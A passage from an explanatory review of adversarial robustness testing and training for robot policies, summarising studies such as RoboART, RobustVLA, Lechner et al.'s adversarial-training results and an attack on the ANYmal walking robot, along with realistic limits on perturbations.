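Changing the table height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while having a person near the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more, which would have been hard to guess.

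The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions: blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. Fine-tuning on this data raised success in those conditions by a factor of 2 to 7. Success also rose by a factor of 2 to 5 under the other colours of light and background, for which they had no new data. The researchers used the edited images to choose where to collect data, but the improvement came from real demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show how much the choice of conditions mattered, because they didn't fine-tune another policy on three hours of data from randomly chosen conditions.

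### What the edited images leave out

RoboART's edits are plausible changes that a person thought of, while an observation attack searches for the most harmful change within a budget. A policy that still works with a person near the table could fail under a small noise pattern that nobody would think to request.

The method also uses only the first image of each episode, so it can't show what happens after the arm misses an object or knocks one over, which is also the main gap in a clean log.

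The changed table height also differs from an observation attack because it changes the correct movement. Under an attack, the robot should act as it would have on the original reading, but if the table is higher, the gripper has to stop sooner. A denoiser trained to turn the edited image back into the original would send the gripper to the wrong height. The coloured light doesn't cause this problem because the correct movement stays the same.

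Much of RoboART's error seems to come from treating an unusual image as a failed attempt, and faulty editing may not be the main source. When Majumdar and colleagues ran the anomaly detector on real images from the hardware trials, the average gaps were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images. The comparison is noisy because they had only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

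*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a later Google DeepMind system that edits an opening image and also uses a video model to generate what the robot's four cameras would see as the policy acts. The team compared the system's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. For the best version, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across different kinds of scene change, but the predicted rates were too low. The team also used the system to find potentially unsafe behaviour, which it then reproduced on the real robot.

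Reported agreement with hardware is even closer for newer video simulators, with a correlation of 0.989 in Jeon and Ye's *RoboWorld* (2026), for example. Such a simulator could supply the states that follow a mistake, but neither system has been tested with worst-case false readings.

### Training on perturbed demonstrations

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, came closer to offline generation. They worked with vision-language-action models, large policies that take in camera images and a written instruction. Starting from a model called π0, they fine-tuned it on recorded demonstrations while altering the data in three ways:

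- A gradient search added the image noise that raised the training loss most, up to 8/255 per pixel.
- A similar search altered the recorded actions by up to 0.03.
- A selection rule applied more ordinary disturbances to the inputs, such as camera errors, and favoured the types that did the most harm.

The algorithm recomputed the searched noise as the model changed, and no robot acted on any of it.

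The researchers then ran the model on a real arm in four tasks, such as picking up a bowl or placing bread on a plate. They disturbed the camera images, the motors, the instructions and the surroundings, with ten trials per task for each kind of disturbance. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's, or 105 more successes in 160 trials. For one task, they also varied the number of demonstrations:

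| Demonstrations | π0 under disturbance | RobustVLA under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65% | 95% |

With 25 demonstrations, altering the data helped much more than quadrupling the number of demonstrations. Without disturbances, both models succeeded every time.

These trials show that training on perturbed logs can make a real robot more reliable. They don't show that the robot can withstand an attacker, because nobody searched for the disturbances that would most harm the trained model. The camera disturbances were blur, dead pixels and similar faults, which Guo and colleagues added to the images digitally.

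It is also unclear how much the searched image noise contributes. In simulation, training on randomly chosen input disturbances gave an average success rate of 62%, about the same as π0's 63%. Favouring the harmful types of disturbance and adding the searched image noise raised it to 72%, with the recorded actions unchanged. But no version left out only the searched image noise, and the hardware trials didn't include these partial versions.

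In simulation, the full method raised the average success rate from 63% to 90% under six camera disturbances, but only from 43% to 51% under six disturbances that changed the robot's movement. Guo and colleagues explain that one wrong movement can take the robot into situations its demonstrations don't cover, and the demonstrations seldom show how to recover. One of the six movement disturbances was an external push, which offline data handled poorly. The physical tests left out pushes because they could damage the arm.

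### When adversarial training made a robot worse

An earlier hardware study, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), had a much less favourable result. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network recognized gestures that switched the robot on and off, and another turned laser scanner readings into motor commands. The researchers trained the networks on recorded examples, with and without protection against worst-case inputs.

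The ordinarily trained networks performed best on the real robot, even though adversarial patterns could make it crash. The protected networks were provably immune to those patterns but drove significantly worse. The strictness of the protection affected the robot's performance more than any other factor.

Lechner and colleagues' stricter training may also explain much of the difference between their results and RobustVLA's. Their algorithm kept training until it could guarantee a limit on the error for every input in a chosen set. RobustVLA only penalized the errors that a three-step search found, and it started from a large pretrained model. Its success rate in simulation without disturbances fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%.

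In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tried newer training methods on driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss of normal accuracy was still about ten times as large as the gain in robustness. An engineer who retrains a working policy on adversarial data should therefore test its normal behaviour on the robot before relying on it.

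### An attack learned in simulation and run on a real robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the walking policy of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with false readings that changed from moment to moment. The policy had already performed well in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground environments. The researchers trained an adversary by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then ran it on the physical robot. The adversary could shift the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3° and alter the commands for walking speed and turning.

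The attack destabilized the real robot on flat ground, as it had in simulation. When the researchers reduced the largest orientation error to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both cases. To avoid damage, they ended the attack before the real robot hit the ground. They applied external forces only in simulation. The paper doesn't give the number of hardware trials, so the agreement between simulator and robot is encouraging but hard to quantify.

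In simulation, the adversary needed at least two of its three tools: false orientation readings, altered commands and small pushes on the feet. On stairs, it first turned the robot towards an edge and then toppled it. A search that treats each logged observation separately couldn't find that sequence, because the turn does no immediate harm.

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries couldn't topple the improved policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and it also resisted them on the physical robot. It followed speed commands about as accurately as before. This method samples adversarial data online, but during training it attacks only a simulated robot.

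### Perturbations that couldn't happen

Shi and colleagues limited their adversary to errors that a real sensor might make. They compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements and found errors of almost 3° on flat indoor ground. They did not let the adversary change joint-angle readings, because modern joint sensors are very accurate. A standard attack budget may permit errors in every reading, regardless of how accurate the sensor is.

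They also limited how quickly the false readings could change. If δₜ is the orientation error at step t, the limits were

|δₜ| ≤ 3° and |δₜ − δₜ₋₁| ≤ 0.3°

with 0.02 seconds between steps. The error therefore needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°. The training also penalized abrupt behaviour by the adversary, because an unrestricted one tended to flip between its two extremes.

Offline generation can produce the same unrealistic flips. As in the earlier worked example, a random starting point can decide which corner of the budget the search reaches, so neighbouring observations in the log can receive opposite errors. An engineer could prevent this by searching all the observations in a recorded sequence together, under both limits. Their searches would no longer be independent, but a computer could still process many episodes in parallel.

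Readings taken at the same moment must also be consistent with each other. ANYmal's policy receives the direction of gravity as three numbers that form a vector of length 1. If the true vector is (0, 0, −1), changing each number by up to 0.1 can produce (0.1, 0.1, −1.1), which has a length of about 1.11 and doesn't correspond to any orientation. Altering the orientation angles and recalculating the vector from them avoids this problem.

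An object edited into camera images has to appear in the right place in every view. Majumdar and colleagues edited the overhead and wrist images separately, and the added objects weren't consistent in shape and position across the two views. Their lighting edits also left the shadows unchanged. The Gemini Robotics Team addressed the inconsistency between views by editing only the overhead image and having a model generate the other three views from it.

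In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) note that computing a new perturbation for each image may not be feasible in the real world, so they also tested a single pattern for all images. Even a single pattern is hard to create physically. A mark on the lens stays in the same place in the image, but a sticker on the table moves and changes shape as a wrist camera approaches it.

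How much it matters that some examples are physically impossible depends on the threat. An intruder who controls the data link can send any numbers the software accepts, including impossible ones, although a detector may flag the inconsistency. For sensor faults and objects in the scene, impossible examples train the defence against errors that will never occur. The results of Lechner and colleagues suggest that this could reduce normal performance somewhat. A dataset that includes impossible readings can also omit common ones, because a coloured lamp can change pixels by far more than 8/255.

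### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares offline and online adversarial data on the same physical robot, and a limited search found no other hardware trial that does. Guo and colleagues did not include a policy trained under attack, and Shi and colleagues did not include one trained on a perturbed log. The robots, tasks and disturbances also differ too much to compare results across the two papers.

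A direct test could train two copies of one walking policy, one on perturbed recordings and the other under attack in a simulator. Both would use the same limits on false readings. New adversaries would then attack each copy on a tethered robot. If one copy stayed upright in 80% of runs and the other in 60%, the researchers would need about 80 runs of each to detect the difference reliably.
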